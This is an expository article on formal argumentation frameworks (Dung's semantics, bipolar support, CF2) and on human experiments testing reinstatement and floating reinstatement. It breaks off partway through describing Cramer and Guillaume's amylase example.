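# How people evaluate arguments: attack, support and graded agreement in argumentation frameworks

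## What the formal models say about accepting an argument

An argumentation framework is a formal model that represents a debate as a graph. The nodes are arguments, and the arrows are attacks, in which one argument counts against another. Phan Minh Dung introduced the model in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), and it has become a standard tool in artificial intelligence research on reasoning from conflicting information. A formal rule determines from the graph which arguments a reasonable person may accept. Several such rules exist and they sometimes give different results, which is one reason researchers have compared them with the judgements of ordinary readers.

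Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, uses a small example about a man named Ralph. Ralph normally goes fishing on Sundays. On Mother's Day he usually visits his parents instead, and in the spring of every leap year his parents go on vacation. Today is a Sunday, it is Mother's Day, and it is a leap year. Three arguments bear on what Ralph does:

- A: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
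- B: Ralph does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents.
- C: Ralph cannot visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they are on vacation.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Someone who had heard only A and B would expect to find Ralph at his parents' house. C defeats B, so A can be accepted again. When an attacked argument recovers because its attacker is defeated, this is called reinstatement.

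### Dung's definitions

Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He defined an argumentation framework as a pair $\langle Ar, att \rangle$, where $Ar$ is a set of arguments and $att \subseteq Ar \times Ar$ is the attack relation. If $(b,a)$ is in $att$, then $b$ attacks $a$. In Ralph's case, $Ar = \{A, B, C\}$ and $att = \{(B,A), (C,B)\}$.

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, note that an argument in such a graph keeps only its identity and its attacks. They credit the theory's wide use to this simplicity but warn against treating it as a complete account of argumentation. The simplification matters a good deal for the experiments because two sets of three arguments with the same two attacks must get the same verdicts, even if one set concerns a fishing trip and the other a murder trial.

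An acceptance semantics is a rule that picks out, using only the graph, the sets of arguments that one may accept together. These sets are called extensions. The standard semantics all rest on two conditions.

A set $S$ is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks an argument in it:

$$\text{there are no } a, b \in S \text{ with } (a,b) \in att.$$

One can hold A and C together, but neither of them together with B. This is a weak condition, because the set $\{B\}$ also meets it, and a person who holds only B has no reply to C. Dung therefore added a condition about replies. A set $S$ *defends* an argument $a$ if, for every attacker of $a$, some member of $S$ attacks that attacker:

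$$\text{for every } b \text{ with } (b,a) \in att \text{ there is a } c \in S \text{ with } (c,b) \in att.$$

So $\{C\}$ defends A, because B is A's only attacker and C attacks B. Every set defends C, even the empty set, because C has no attackers. $F(S)$ denotes the set of all arguments that $S$ defends.

A set $S$ is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so that $S \subseteq F(S)$. Ralph's graph has three admissible sets: the empty set, $\{C\}$ and $\{A, C\}$. The set $\{A\}$ is not admissible because B attacks A and A does not attack B.

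*Complete* semantics also requires the set to contain every argument it defends. In symbols, $S$ is a complete extension if it is conflict-free and $S = F(S)$. $\{C\}$ fails because it defends A but doesn't contain it, and $\{A, C\}$ is the only complete extension. Dung described complete extensions as the positions of a confident rational agent who believes everything he can defend.

The other two semantics choose among the positions that remain. The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension, or equivalently the smallest set with $S = F(S)$. In a finite graph one can build it from nothing. Start with the empty set and add what it defends, then add what the new set defends, and stop when nothing changes:

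$$F(\emptyset) = \{C\}, \qquad F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}, \qquad F(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}.$$

The first step adds the unattacked argument, and the second adds the argument it defends. A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. For Ralph, this is again $\{A, C\}$. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, and in a simple chain of attacks like this one, the two are the same.

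Dung also defined the stricter stable semantics, under which the accepted set must attack every argument outside it. Some graphs have no such set. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) still starts from his four semantics.

### The same rules as labels

Sets of arguments are awkward to compare with the answers of a person who has read a debate and given an opinion on each argument in turn. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, restated the theory in a form closer to such answers. Each argument gets one of three labels, by the following rules:

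- An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out.
- An argument is *out* if at least one of its attackers is in.
- Otherwise it is *undecided*.

Labelling an argument "in" means accepting it, "out" means rejecting it, and "undecided" means taking no position. In Ralph's graph, C has no attackers, so the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially, and C is in. B is out because C attacks it. A is in because its only attacker, B, is out.

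Three arguments with three possible labels each give 27 combinations, and only this one obeys the rules. A person cannot label every argument undecided, because the rules fix C's label, and the labels of B and A follow from it.

Caminada proved that the labellings that obey the rules correspond one to one to Dung's complete extensions: the arguments that are in form the extension. The grounded extension belongs to the labelling with the fewest arguments in and the most undecided. Preferred extensions belong to the labellings in which the set of arguments that are in is as large as it can be. (Fewest and largest refer here to inclusion between sets, not to a count.)

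Caminada interprets each permitted labelling as a reasonable position that its holder can defend when challenged. Others may disagree with the position, but they cannot show that it is internally inconsistent.

### Where grounded and preferred semantics part

The semantics give different results when arguments attack each other. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One argument is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, and the graph contains nothing else.

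The rules permit three labellings of the Quaker and Republican arguments. If the Quaker argument is in, the Republican argument must be out because it has an attacker that is in, and this permits the Quaker argument to be in. The reverse assignment also works. Both arguments can also be undecided, since then neither has an attacker that is in and neither has all its attackers out.

Grounded semantics accepts neither the Quaker argument nor the Republican argument. Its construction starts from the empty set, and both arguments have attackers. The empty set contains nothing to counter those attackers, so neither argument can be added and the grounded extension is empty. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, one with the Quaker argument and one with the Republican argument. The empty set, which leaves both arguments undecided, is not a preferred extension because each of the other two accepts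 more.

When a semantics yields several extensions, we need a further definition of when a single argument is accepted. An argument is *sceptically* accepted if it belongs to every extension, and *credulously* accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, both Nixon arguments are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted. Grounded semantics yields a single extension, so the two definitions agree, and neither argument is accepted.

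A third argument can break such a tie. In Dung's opening example, a speaker from one of two warring countries complains that negotiation is impossible because the other government does not recognise his. His opponent replies that the non-recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify withholding recognition. This new argument attacks the opponent's reply and has no attacker itself, so it is in, the reply is out, and the original complaint is in. Grounded and preferred semantics agree again.

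In some loops of attacks, no argument can consistently be accepted or rejected. In Caminada's example of three witnesses, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says the same of Elmo, and Elmo says the same of Bert. Suppose that Bert's argument is in. Then Ernie's is out, so Elmo's is in, so Bert's is out, which is a contradiction. Supposing that Bert's argument is out leads to a similar contradiction. All three arguments must therefore stay undecided under both grounded and preferred semantics. CF2 semantics, a later proposal, treats such loops differently.

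The tie matters most when something else depends on it. In a variant of Ralph's story, nobody is sure where his parents are. One argument is that they are on vacation in Portugal, another is that they are in Norway, and in either case Ralph cannot visit them. The two arguments attack each other, and both attack B. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, one with Portugal and one with Norway. A belongs to both, so A is sceptically accepted and Ralph goes fishing. Grounded semantics accepts nothing, because every argument in the graph has an attacker. This pattern is called floating reinstatement.

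Caminada doubted that preferred semantics gets such cases right. The labelling that leaves all four arguments undecided obeys the rules, and he thought that other labellings accepting more was a weak reason to dismiss it. He granted that intuition often favours the bolder conclusion. But he argued that this intuition assumes one of the two rival arguments must be in, whereas some graphs, like the one with the three witnesses, cannot be labelled using only in and out. The main question is whether a person who cannot tell which of two incompatible stories is true may still rely on what both imply.

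### Support that is not defence

So far, one argument has been able to help another only by attacking its attacker, as C helps A by attacking B. People also support an argument directly, by giving evidence for a premise or another reason for the conclusion. Suppose somebody adds a fourth argument, S, to Ralph's case: "The newspaper on the doorstep is the Sunday edition, so it is Sunday." S supports the premise of A and attacks nothing.

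Removing B shows the difference between C and S. If Ralph's parents had never expected a visit on Mother's Day, nobody would have put B forward, and C would have been irrelevant to fishing. S would still be a reason to believe A. In Dung's framework, however, S is a node without arrows, so it is trivially in and has no effect on the label of A, whatever else the graph contains.

A *bipolar* framework represents such arguments by adding a second relation, support. It is a triple $\langle Ar, att, sup \rangle$, in which $sup \subseteq Ar \times Ar$. Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, assumed that attack and support are independent, whereas defence is defined in terms of attacks. They illustrated the difference with reporters discussing whether to publish a piece of information. One says it is important and the paper must publish it. Another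 objects that it concerns a private person who has not agreed. A third answers that the person is a minister and therefore not private, which defends the first argument. A further argument, that the information concerns public health and is therefore important, supports the first argument directly.

Somebody then says that the minister has resigned, which defeats the defence. The privacy objection is now accepted, so the argument for publication is rejected. The public health argument is unaffected. Dung's framework cannot express how much that argument should weigh against the objection, and a bipolar framework needs an additional rule to determine this.

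Researchers have not agreed on a single rule, partly because "support" covers several relations. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, compared three readings. On the deductive reading, whoever accepts the supporting argument must accept the supported one. On the necessary reading, nobody can accept the supported argument without accepting the supporting one. On the evidential reading, an ordinary argument can be accepted only if a chain of support links it to arguments that need no support.

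Whether support is treated as necessary or deductive affects what counts as an attack. When support is necessary, an attack on the supporter carries over to what it supports. For example, if a lamp can light only when the electric meter works, a report that the meter has failed also counts against the lamp's lighting. When support is deductive, the attack does not carry over. Suppose Liverpool wins the football league if it wins its last match, but also if Manchester fails to win its own. An injury to Liverpool's best player counts against a win in the last match, but not in the same way against the league title, which Liverpool may still get through Manchester's failure.

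Researchers disagree about whether to model a supporting argument as a separate node or as part of a larger argument. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* reports that Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex argued for separate nodes because, when one speaker backs up another, it is unnatural to describe this as a revision of the other's argument.

### What an experiment can test

Dung presented his theory as a study of the mechanism humans use when they argue. He accepted that no formal proof could show the theory to be correct, so he offered examples instead. Some came from game theory and the stable marriage problem, and others from existing logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. These examples show how much the theory can represent, but they do not show how people weigh arguments. Experiments can provide that evidence.

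**Do people see the same graph?** Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, point out that models of dialogue usually assume that all participants recognise the same attack relation. They find this unrealistic for something like a raw transcript of a television debate, where speakers leave premises unstated and are sometimes deliberately vague. Even in Ralph's case, a reader might well think that A attacks B too, because their conclusions contradict each other. With C present, A and C are in and B is out on either reading. Without C, B is in and A is out if only B attacks A, but if the attack is mutual, the two arguments are tied like the two about Nixon.

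An extension sorts arguments into accepted and not accepted, while a labelling marks each argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Polberg and Hunter object that these categories hide differences in how strongly people agree or disagree. For example, a mother may disagree with letting her eight-year-old daughter spend the night at a friend's house, and disagree far more strongly with letting her go alone to a heavy metal concert. A labelling would mark both as out. Alternatives include the epistemic approach, which gives each argument a probability interpreted as a degree of belief, and graded semantics, which compute a strength for each argument from the graph.

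A doctor may answer every objection that a patient raises against giving up smoking, and so hold a winning position under any of Dung's semantics, while the patient remains unconvinced. The patient may have kept an objection to himself, but he may also have none. In *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) argue that a person may reasonably reject an argument out of doubt alone. In their example, someone claims that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins is reluctant to believe the premise but has no counterargument to add to the graph. Under complete semantics, the listener must still accept the argument, because nothing attacks it. Under admissible semantics, the listener may reject it, but admissible sets do not take support into account at all. Müller and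 colleagues propose semantics that lie between the two.

The same doubt can arise about C. A reader who finds it hard to believe that Ralph's parents go away every leap year may decline to accept C and its defence of A. If a reader rejects A, the rejection alone does not show whether the reader doubted C, failed to see that C attacks B, or accepted C and saw that it attacks B but still did not think this made A acceptable again.

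## Whether a defended argument regains belief

All of Dung's semantics accept the argument that Ralph goes fishing once its attacker is defeated by the argument about the leap year. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies that tested whether people's belief recovers in the same way. One used chains of three arguments like Ralph's, and the other added a fourth argument to create a case of floating reinstatement.

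### A chain of three arguments

Twenty people took part in the study of simple chains. The researchers approached them in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai, asked how well they knew English, and told them that the task contained no trick questions. The questionnaire used six sets of arguments about everyday matters such as car batteries, passwords and anti-virus software. One set concerns a woman called Mary:

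- A: Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill.
- B: Mary has a speech disorder, so she limits her phone usage.
- C: Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder.

The conclusion of B denies the premise of A, and the conclusion of C denies the premise of B. Rahwan and colleagues built all six sets this way to make the attacks explicit and one-way, so that B attacks A but A does not attack B.

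Participants saw each set in three stages, first A alone, then A with B, then all three arguments. At every stage they rated the conclusion of A (here, that Mary has a large phone bill) on a scale from 1 ("certainly false") through 4 ("as false as true") to 7 ("certainly true"). Each person gave eighteen ratings across the six sets. Half of the participants worked through the sets in reverse order, but the stages within a set always came in the same order, and nobody was allowed to look ahead.

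| Arguments shown | Formal label of A | Mean confidence in A's conclusion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| A and B | out | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| A, B and C | in | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Rahwan and colleagues tested the differences between stages with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between average ratings with the variation in the ratings. Confidence fell when B appeared (F(1,19) = 26.8, p < .001) and rose when C appeared (F(1,19) = 9.9, p = .005), but ended lower than it began (F(1,19) = 9.1, p = .007). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stage had no effect. After C appeared, confidence regained 1.2 of the 1.9 points it had lost, a little under two thirds.

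The mean rating after B was 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. A is out at that stage, but on average the participants did not think its conclusion was false. This is probably partly because the question asked about A's conclusion, while B denies only A's premise. Someone who learns that Mary limits her phone usage loses that reason to expect a large bill, but Mary could still have an expensive contract.

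### Why the formal theory misses the shortfall

The fall and rise in belief agree with every classical semantics, but these semantics don't predict that belief in A recovers only partly. As in Ralph's case, they all label A "in" once C has defeated B, the same label A had when it stood alone. A theory that assigns only labels therefore cannot represent people's lower belief in A the second time.

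Dung's theory predicts ratings only if we also assume that arguments with the same label are held with equal confidence. Madakkatel, Rahwan and colleagues stated this assumption as a hypothesis when they first reported the study in 2009, in *Formal Argumentation and Human Reasoning*, and the data went against it. A defender of Dung could drop the assumption and read "in" as any confidence above some threshold. The theory would then be consistent with the data, but it would not explain why the rating fell from 5.9 to 5.2.

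The shortfall was not inevitable either. Madakkatel and colleagues give the example of Tweety, who flies because it is a bird. Somebody objects that Tweety is a penguin, and somebody else replies that this observation is unreliable. A person who has heard the objection fail might reasonably be more confident that Tweety flies than a person who heard only the opening argument. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, later described a setting in which this would be rational. If people search for counterarguments to test a hypothesis, a hypothesis that has survived one such test is better justified than an untested one. The participants in Dubai, however, were less confident in a defended argument than in an unchallenged one.

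Rahwan and colleagues suggested that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others. People in reasoning experiments can usually find fault with what they read, but they suspend their disbelief for the sake of the exercise. When the experimenter raises an objection, some of them stop suspending it. A reader who has been thinking about Mary's speech disorder may begin to wonder whether she has some other reason to keep her calls short, which C does not rule out. The researchers concluded that software that argues with people may do better to avoid a topic that would bring up an objection, even if it has a good answer ready.

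A simpler possibility is that C weakened B without fully defeating it. Rahwan and colleagues asked a separate group of eighteen people to rate the conclusion of B, first on its own and then together with C. The mean fell from 5.1 to 4.1 (F(6,12) = 3.8, p = .02), so C did weaken B, as they wanted to establish. But 4.1 is again the middle of the scale. Someone who still thinks Mary is about as likely as not to limit her phone usage has good reason to be less sure that her bill is large than someone who never considered the possibility. These ratings cannot be applied directly to the main study, because the eighteen people had not read A, but they do suggest that B kept some of its force, whereas the formal graph treats B as rejected. Graded semantics, which give each argument a numerical strength, can represent such a weakened attacker.

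### Two defenders in conflict

The semantics disagree about floating reinstatement, as in the variant of Ralph's story where his parents are either in Portugal or in Norway. To test it, Rahwan and colleagues recruited 47 more people in the same way and assigned them at random to two groups. One group again saw a chain with a single defender. The other saw two defenders that conflict. The researchers wrote four new sets of arguments for this study, including one about an animal called Cody:

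- A: Cody does not fly, so he cannot escape by flying.
- B: Cody is a bird, so he flies.
- C: Cody is a rabbit, so he is not a bird.
- D: Cody is a cat, so he is not a bird.

B denies the premise of A, and C and D each deny the premise of B. Since no animal is both a rabbit and a cat, Rahwan and colleagues also counted C and D as attacking each other. Participants in the group with a single defender never saw D. As before, everyone rated the conclusion of A three times. The order of the stages was again fixed, according to *Experiments for Assessing Floating Reinstatement in Argument-based Reasoning* (Rahwan, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2010), a conference report on the same data.

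As with Portugal and Norway, grounded semantics accepts none of the four arguments, while preferred semantics accepts A whichever defender it accepts. If people follow grounded semantics, two conflicting defenders should restore less belief in A than one undisputed defender. If they follow preferred semantics, the two cases should restore the same amount.

Rahwan and colleagues detected no difference between simple and floating reinstatement. They published the mean ratings only as a chart, but the statistical tests show the same pattern as the earlier study. Confidence in A fell after B (F(1,45) = 34.9, p < .001), rose after the defence (F(1,45) = 13.7, p < .001) and stayed below its first level (F(1,45) = 9.0, p < .01). None of these changes differed significantly between the groups (p = .67, .60 and .92). Participants found the problems with two defenders slightly harder to understand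 (an average rating of 4.0, against 4.6 in the other group), but understanding was not reliably related to how far they accepted A. The researchers concluded that floating reinstatement works as well as simple reinstatement and that the results clearly favour preferred semantics.

Rahwan and colleagues also tried to find out which version of preferred semantics people follow. Accepting A only after taking a side, for instance by deciding that Cody is a rabbit, would fit credulous acceptance, which requires membership of at least one extension. Accepting A because Cody is not a bird in either case would fit sceptical acceptance. Participants in the group with two defenders were therefore asked whether C was the better argument, D was, or the two were about equally good. Those with a preference showed no more recovery than those without one in any of the four sets (p between .23 and .48). This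 points to sceptical acceptance, but Rahwan and colleagues left the question open because the data did not show whether participants would have been willing to commit to C or to D.

The case for preferred semantics is weaker than the experimenters made it sound. They counted every argument outside the grounded extension as rejected. With Caminada's three labels, however, grounded semantics labels A "out" while nothing attacks B, and "undecided" once C and D are added. Someone who followed grounded semantics could therefore also become less negative about A at the last stage. The rise in confidence is little help in deciding which semantics is right, so the argument against grounded semantics rests on the comparison between the two groups. The experimenters found no difference between the groups, and the estimated effects were tiny, but with 47 people in all, this doesn't show that there is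 no difference.

A more serious difficulty is that the materials may not have made the conflict between C and D clear to participants. Both arguments have the conclusion that Cody is not a bird, although Rahwan and colleagues describe the conclusions as contradictory. Only the premises conflict, and participants had to notice this unaided. In another set, one defender is that Louis pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and the other is that he pressed the clutch instead, but a driver can press both. If a participant took C and D as compatible reasons, neither defender had an attacker, and grounded semantics then accepts A too. Rahwan and colleagues did not check whether participants saw the conflict.

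The result may also depend on the example. Rahwan and colleagues recall that the philosopher John Horty wrote in 2002 that most people he showed a case of this type were suspicious of the conclusion shared by two conflicting pieces of evidence, though he admitted he had done no formal survey. His impression need not contradict the Dubai result. A listener who hears two witnesses disagree may come to trust neither, whereas Cody's being either a rabbit or a cat gives the reader no reason to think he might be a bird.

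### Repeating the study with a larger sample

Grossi and Modgil, who proposed a graded semantics, cited the shortfall as evidence for the general principle that, other things being equal, an argument is better the fewer attackers it has. Prakken and de Winter objected in 2018 that the experiments could not support this principle. Three years later, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study of simple chains and added two variants that changed how participants encountered the arguments. They did not repeat the study of floating reinstatement.

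The researchers recruited 130 volunteers for each version through personal contacts and ran the survey online. They kept the six original sets and added two of their own, one about a phone that cannot be charged and one about animal testing. Each participant rated four sets drawn at random. Removing incomplete responses left 103 people in the straight replication, 96 in the version that showed all the arguments at once, and 110 in the version that began with general background.

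The replication succeeded. Ratings again fell after B and rose after C, and the mean rating at the last stage was 5.21, compared with 5.61 for A alone (t(102) = 4.636, p < .001). This 0.4-point shortfall is smaller than the original study's 0.7, but the replication had five times as many participants and drew them from a different population, which makes it hard to dismiss the effect as an accident of one small sample in Dubai.

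The shortfall may come from surprise. Participants who have just rated their confidence in A may feel let down when they meet an objection, and so not fully return to their earlier view. If so, participants who read A, B and C together and give a single rating should end up more confident. When this was tested, their mean rating was 5.12, not significantly different from the 5.21 of those who had read the arguments in sequence (p = .496).

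Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues took this as evidence against the explanation in terms of suspended disbelief. It counts against one version of that explanation, in which the shortfall depends on when the objection arrives. But B is an objection from the experimenter whether it arrives early or late, and it could prompt people to think of further objections in either case. The experiment does make it unlikely that the shortfall is a by-product of asking for several ratings in a row. The people who saw all the arguments at once never rated A alone, and their mean was still about half a standard deviation below the opening ratings in the replication. However, the researchers note that the task may have been harder in this version of the experiment. More people abandoned it (26 per cent, against 21 and 15 per cent for the other two), and people who find a task difficult may choose ratings nearer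 the neutral middle of the scale.

The version with background information tested a suggestion by Prakken and de Winter. A participant who reads only that the battery of Alex's car is not working, and that the car will therefore halt, has no particular reason to consider whether someone has just changed the battery. If she first learns that a newly changed battery works, and that nobody can change one when the garage is closed, she can allow for these possibilities from the start, so her first rating should be lower. By the end she has learnt that the garage was closed, which is evidence that the battery was not changed, so her last rating should be higher than it would otherwise have been. In probabilistic terms, she is updating on evidence, and the gap between the two ratings should narrow or disappear.

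Participants who had read the background gave higher ratings than the replication group at both stages (F(1,211) = 12.9, p < .001), and ratings dropped by about the same amount from the first stage to the last in both groups (p = .269 for the difference). Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues had predicted the higher ratings at the last stage but not at the first. They suggest that the background may have reassured people, because readers who know how an argument could fail and see no sign that it has may trust it more. The experiment did not test this explanation.

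### Readers who saw other attacks

None of these variants addresses the objection that participants may have had a different graph in mind. Rahwan and colleagues assumed that each attack ran one way. In the battery set, B's premise is that the battery was changed today, and C's is that the garage was closed, which is taken as evidence that the battery was not changed. But a reader can just as well reason that the battery was changed, so it must have been changed somewhere else, and C is wrong. For this reader, B and C attack each other.

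A mutual attack between B and C changes the verdict reached in Ralph's case, whereas one between A and B does not. Either A and C are in and B is out, or B is in and A and C are out. Preferred semantics allows either position, so A is accepted credulously but not sceptically, and grounded semantics does not accept A. Prakken and de Winter reached a similar result with a more detailed model, in which each argument's premise also counts as an argument and can attack whatever denies it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues cite an experiment by Cramer and Guillaume which found that some people read such examples this way.

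If some participants in each sample read the arguments this way, their lower ratings would pull down the average even if everyone else had regained full confidence in A. A fall in the published mean from 5.9 to 5.2 could therefore come from nearly everyone becoming slightly less sure, or from a minority who remained undecided while the rest returned to their first rating. Only the first case would show that individuals believe a defended argument less than an unchallenged one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask participants which arguments they thought attacked which, and Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues recommend doing this with separate groups.

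They mention other explanations that their experiments don't rule out. A always came first, even for the people who saw everything together, and the order may have affected which attacks participants perceived or how firmly they held to an early impression. Participants may also have drawn on what they already knew. For example, a reader who has heard of singers with a stammer will give little weight to C in the set about Mary. The new set on animal testing, where one might expect personal opinions to have the most influence, produced ratings much like the others, which is mildly reassuring.

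### From one argument to a general principle

Even if all these alternatives could be ruled out, the experiments would still compare A only with itself, before and after an exchange of objections. The principle that fewer attackers are better also covers different arguments. For example, it ranks an unchallenged argument about Mary's phone bill above a successfully defended argument about Alex's car. Prakken and de Winter pointed out that participants never made such a comparison. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues conclude that the data could at best support a narrower claim, that the same argument is better without attackers than with them. They do not think the data establish even this while other explanations remain open. They consider it a separate problem whether findings about how people argue could ever justify a rule about how they ought to argue.

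A later experiment did ask people to compare different arguments. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed 1,048 people in Britain and the United States a chain of three arguments and asked them to rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. In one version, A is the claim that it will not rain today, B is the argument that it will because there are clouds, and C is the reply that those are cumulus clouds, which do not produce rain. The other version was about natural and laboratory-produced water. Some participants also saw a drawing of the graph.

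The principle of void precedence ranks an argument without attackers above any argument that has them, so in this chain C should be rated above both A and B. Between 44.4 and 69.8 per cent of participants rated it that way, depending on the group. Ratings chosen at random would do this 24 per cent of the time, so there is a real tendency in the predicted direction. The content may partly explain this tendency, however, since C also gives the most specific information.

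Far fewer people complied with simple reinstatement, which here required C to be at least as strong as A, and A to be stronger than B. Between 10.3 and 16.5 per cent did so, compared with the 16 per cent expected from random ratings. The two studies asked different questions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Dubai study. Rahwan and colleagues had asked how far people believed the conclusion of A, while Petrović and colleagues asked how strong A was as an argument. In the version about the weather, A is a claim with no reason attached, so a participant could be convinced by C that it will stay dry and still rate A as the weakest of the three.

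## Which acceptance rule fits when arguments attack each other in cycles

Grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics produce the same results on a simple chain of arguments, so a chain cannot show which one people follow. Floating reinstatement distinguishes grounded from preferred semantics, but to distinguish preferred from CF2, experimenters need loops like the one formed by Caminada's three witnesses, each of whom calls another unreliable.

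Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, put such a loop into a story about buried treasure. A visitor to an island asks the inhabitants where to dig, knowing that some of them want to deceive him. Five of them answer:

- Lisa says that Mila and Olivia are not trustworthy.
- Mila says that Neil and Olivia are not trustworthy.
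- Neil says that Lisa and Olivia are not trustworthy.
- Olivia says that Peter is not trustworthy.
- Peter accuses nobody.

Each of them also names a place where treasure lies and argues that the visitor should dig there. Accusing someone counts as an attack on that person's argument, so the arguments of Lisa, Mila and Neil attack one another in a ring, all three attack Olivia's, and Olivia's attacks Peter's.

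Grounded semantics accepts nothing, because every argument has an attacker. Preferred semantics cannot accept anyone in the ring, for the same reason as with Caminada's three witnesses. That leaves Olivia without a defender. Peter has none either, because only the three in the ring accuse Olivia. The only admissible set is therefore the empty set, and all five arguments stay undecided.

### How CF2 semantics resolves a ring

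CF2 semantics, which Baroni, Giacomin and Guida proposed in 2005, drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It still forbids them to attack each other, and it settles arguments in the direction in which the attacks run. The ring comes first, because no attack reaches it from outside. Any two of its members conflict, so only one of the three can be accepted. Suppose it is Lisa's. She accuses Olivia, so Olivia's argument drops out. Nobody else accuses Peter, so his argument is in. Starting from Mila or Neil leads to the same place, and there are three extensions (with initials for names):

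$$\{L, P\}, \qquad \{M, P\}, \qquad \{N, P\}.$$

The general definition divides a framework into components. Two arguments belong to the same component if one can follow the arrows from each to the other, and an argument on no loop is a component by itself. For a set $S$, let $D(S)$ contain every argument that a member of $S$ attacks from a different component. Then $S$ is a CF2 extension in either of two cases:

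- The framework has a single component, and $S$ is a maximal conflict-free set in it.
- The framework has several components and, for each component $C$, the set $S \cap C$ is a CF2 extension of what remains of $C$ without $D(S)$.

The islanders form the components $\{L, M, N\}$, $\{O\}$ and $\{P\}$. If $S = \{L, P\}$, then $D(S) = \{O\}$. Removing $O$ leaves the ring $\{L, M, N\}$ intact, and $\{L\}$ is a maximal conflict-free set in it. Olivia's component is now empty, and $S$ contains all of Peter's.

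A drawback of this verdict is that a visitor who accepts Lisa's argument has no answer to Neil. Caminada's doubt about floating reinstatement, that the bolder verdict assumes one of the rivals must be right, applies even more strongly here. At most one of Lisa, Mila and Neil is trustworthy, since of any two, one accuses the other. But it may be that none of them is, and then their accusations give no reason to reject Olivia's argument. CF2 rejects it only by assuming that one of the three is trustworthy.

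Participants in experiments give one verdict on each argument, whereas preferred and CF2 semantics may yield several extensions. Cramer and Guillaume therefore combined the extensions into one prediction for each argument. The prediction is that people will accept an argument if every extension contains it, reject it if every extension attacks it, and otherwise remain undecided. On the island, CF2 predicts that people reject Olivia's argument, accept Peter's and stay undecided about the other three.

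### Which conflicts people read as one-way

Such predictions mean little if participants read one-way attacks as mutual, as some may have done in Dubai. *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) tested how often this happens, using the Dubai arguments and many new ones.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Luxembourg each saw fifty pairs of arguments and marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Cramer and Guillaume inferred the attacks from these answers, recording a one-way attack if a student accepted one argument and rejected the other, and a mutual attack if the student marked both as undecided. Fourteen researchers in formal argumentation instead read whole sets of arguments and ticked the attacks they saw. The table gives the percentage of each kind of judgement for four types of conflict.

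| How the second argument opposes the first | Students: one-way attack on the first | Students: mutual | Experts: one-way attack on the first | Experts: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It denies a premise | 16 | 69 | 42 | 52 |
| It cites a more recent publication | 56 | 38 | 36 | 57 |
| It calls the source untrustworthy | 77 | 4 | 65 | 0.4 |
| It corrects mistakes in the source | 83 | 4 | 89 | 11 |

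All the one-way attacks in the Dubai experiments were of the first sort, and most readers took them as mutual. This strengthens the suspicion that participants there were not judging the chain the experimenters had designed. The conflict between the two defenders was also less clear than intended. Experts saw no attack between pairs like "Cody is a rabbit" and "Cody is a cat" in 43 per cent of their judgements, and students saw none in 19 per cent of theirs.

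The students' attacks were inferred from their verdicts, so a student who simply doubted both arguments would have marked both as undecided and been counted as seeing a mutual attack. The experts reported attacks directly, which may partly explain why they saw one-way attacks on premises more often. Even so, both groups clearly treated some conflicts as one-way, and attacks on a source's reliability worked well as one-way attacks for both. Cramer and Guillaume used such attacks in their later materials.

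### Drawing the attacks and then judging the arguments

They next gave 130 Luxembourg students four sets of arguments that had done well in these tests. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) reported the students' final verdicts. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) added the students' drawings of the attacks and the answers they gave before discussion. Both papers describe the same experiment, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

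Forty-five students saw a chain of three arguments, 60 saw floating reinstatement, and 25 saw a ring of three with the same structure as the island example. One floating reinstatement set is about a specimen of amylase. A 1972 encyclopaedia describes amylase as an enzyme, and a 2006 article states that it is not one. In 2011, two laboratories correct mistakes in the article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one.

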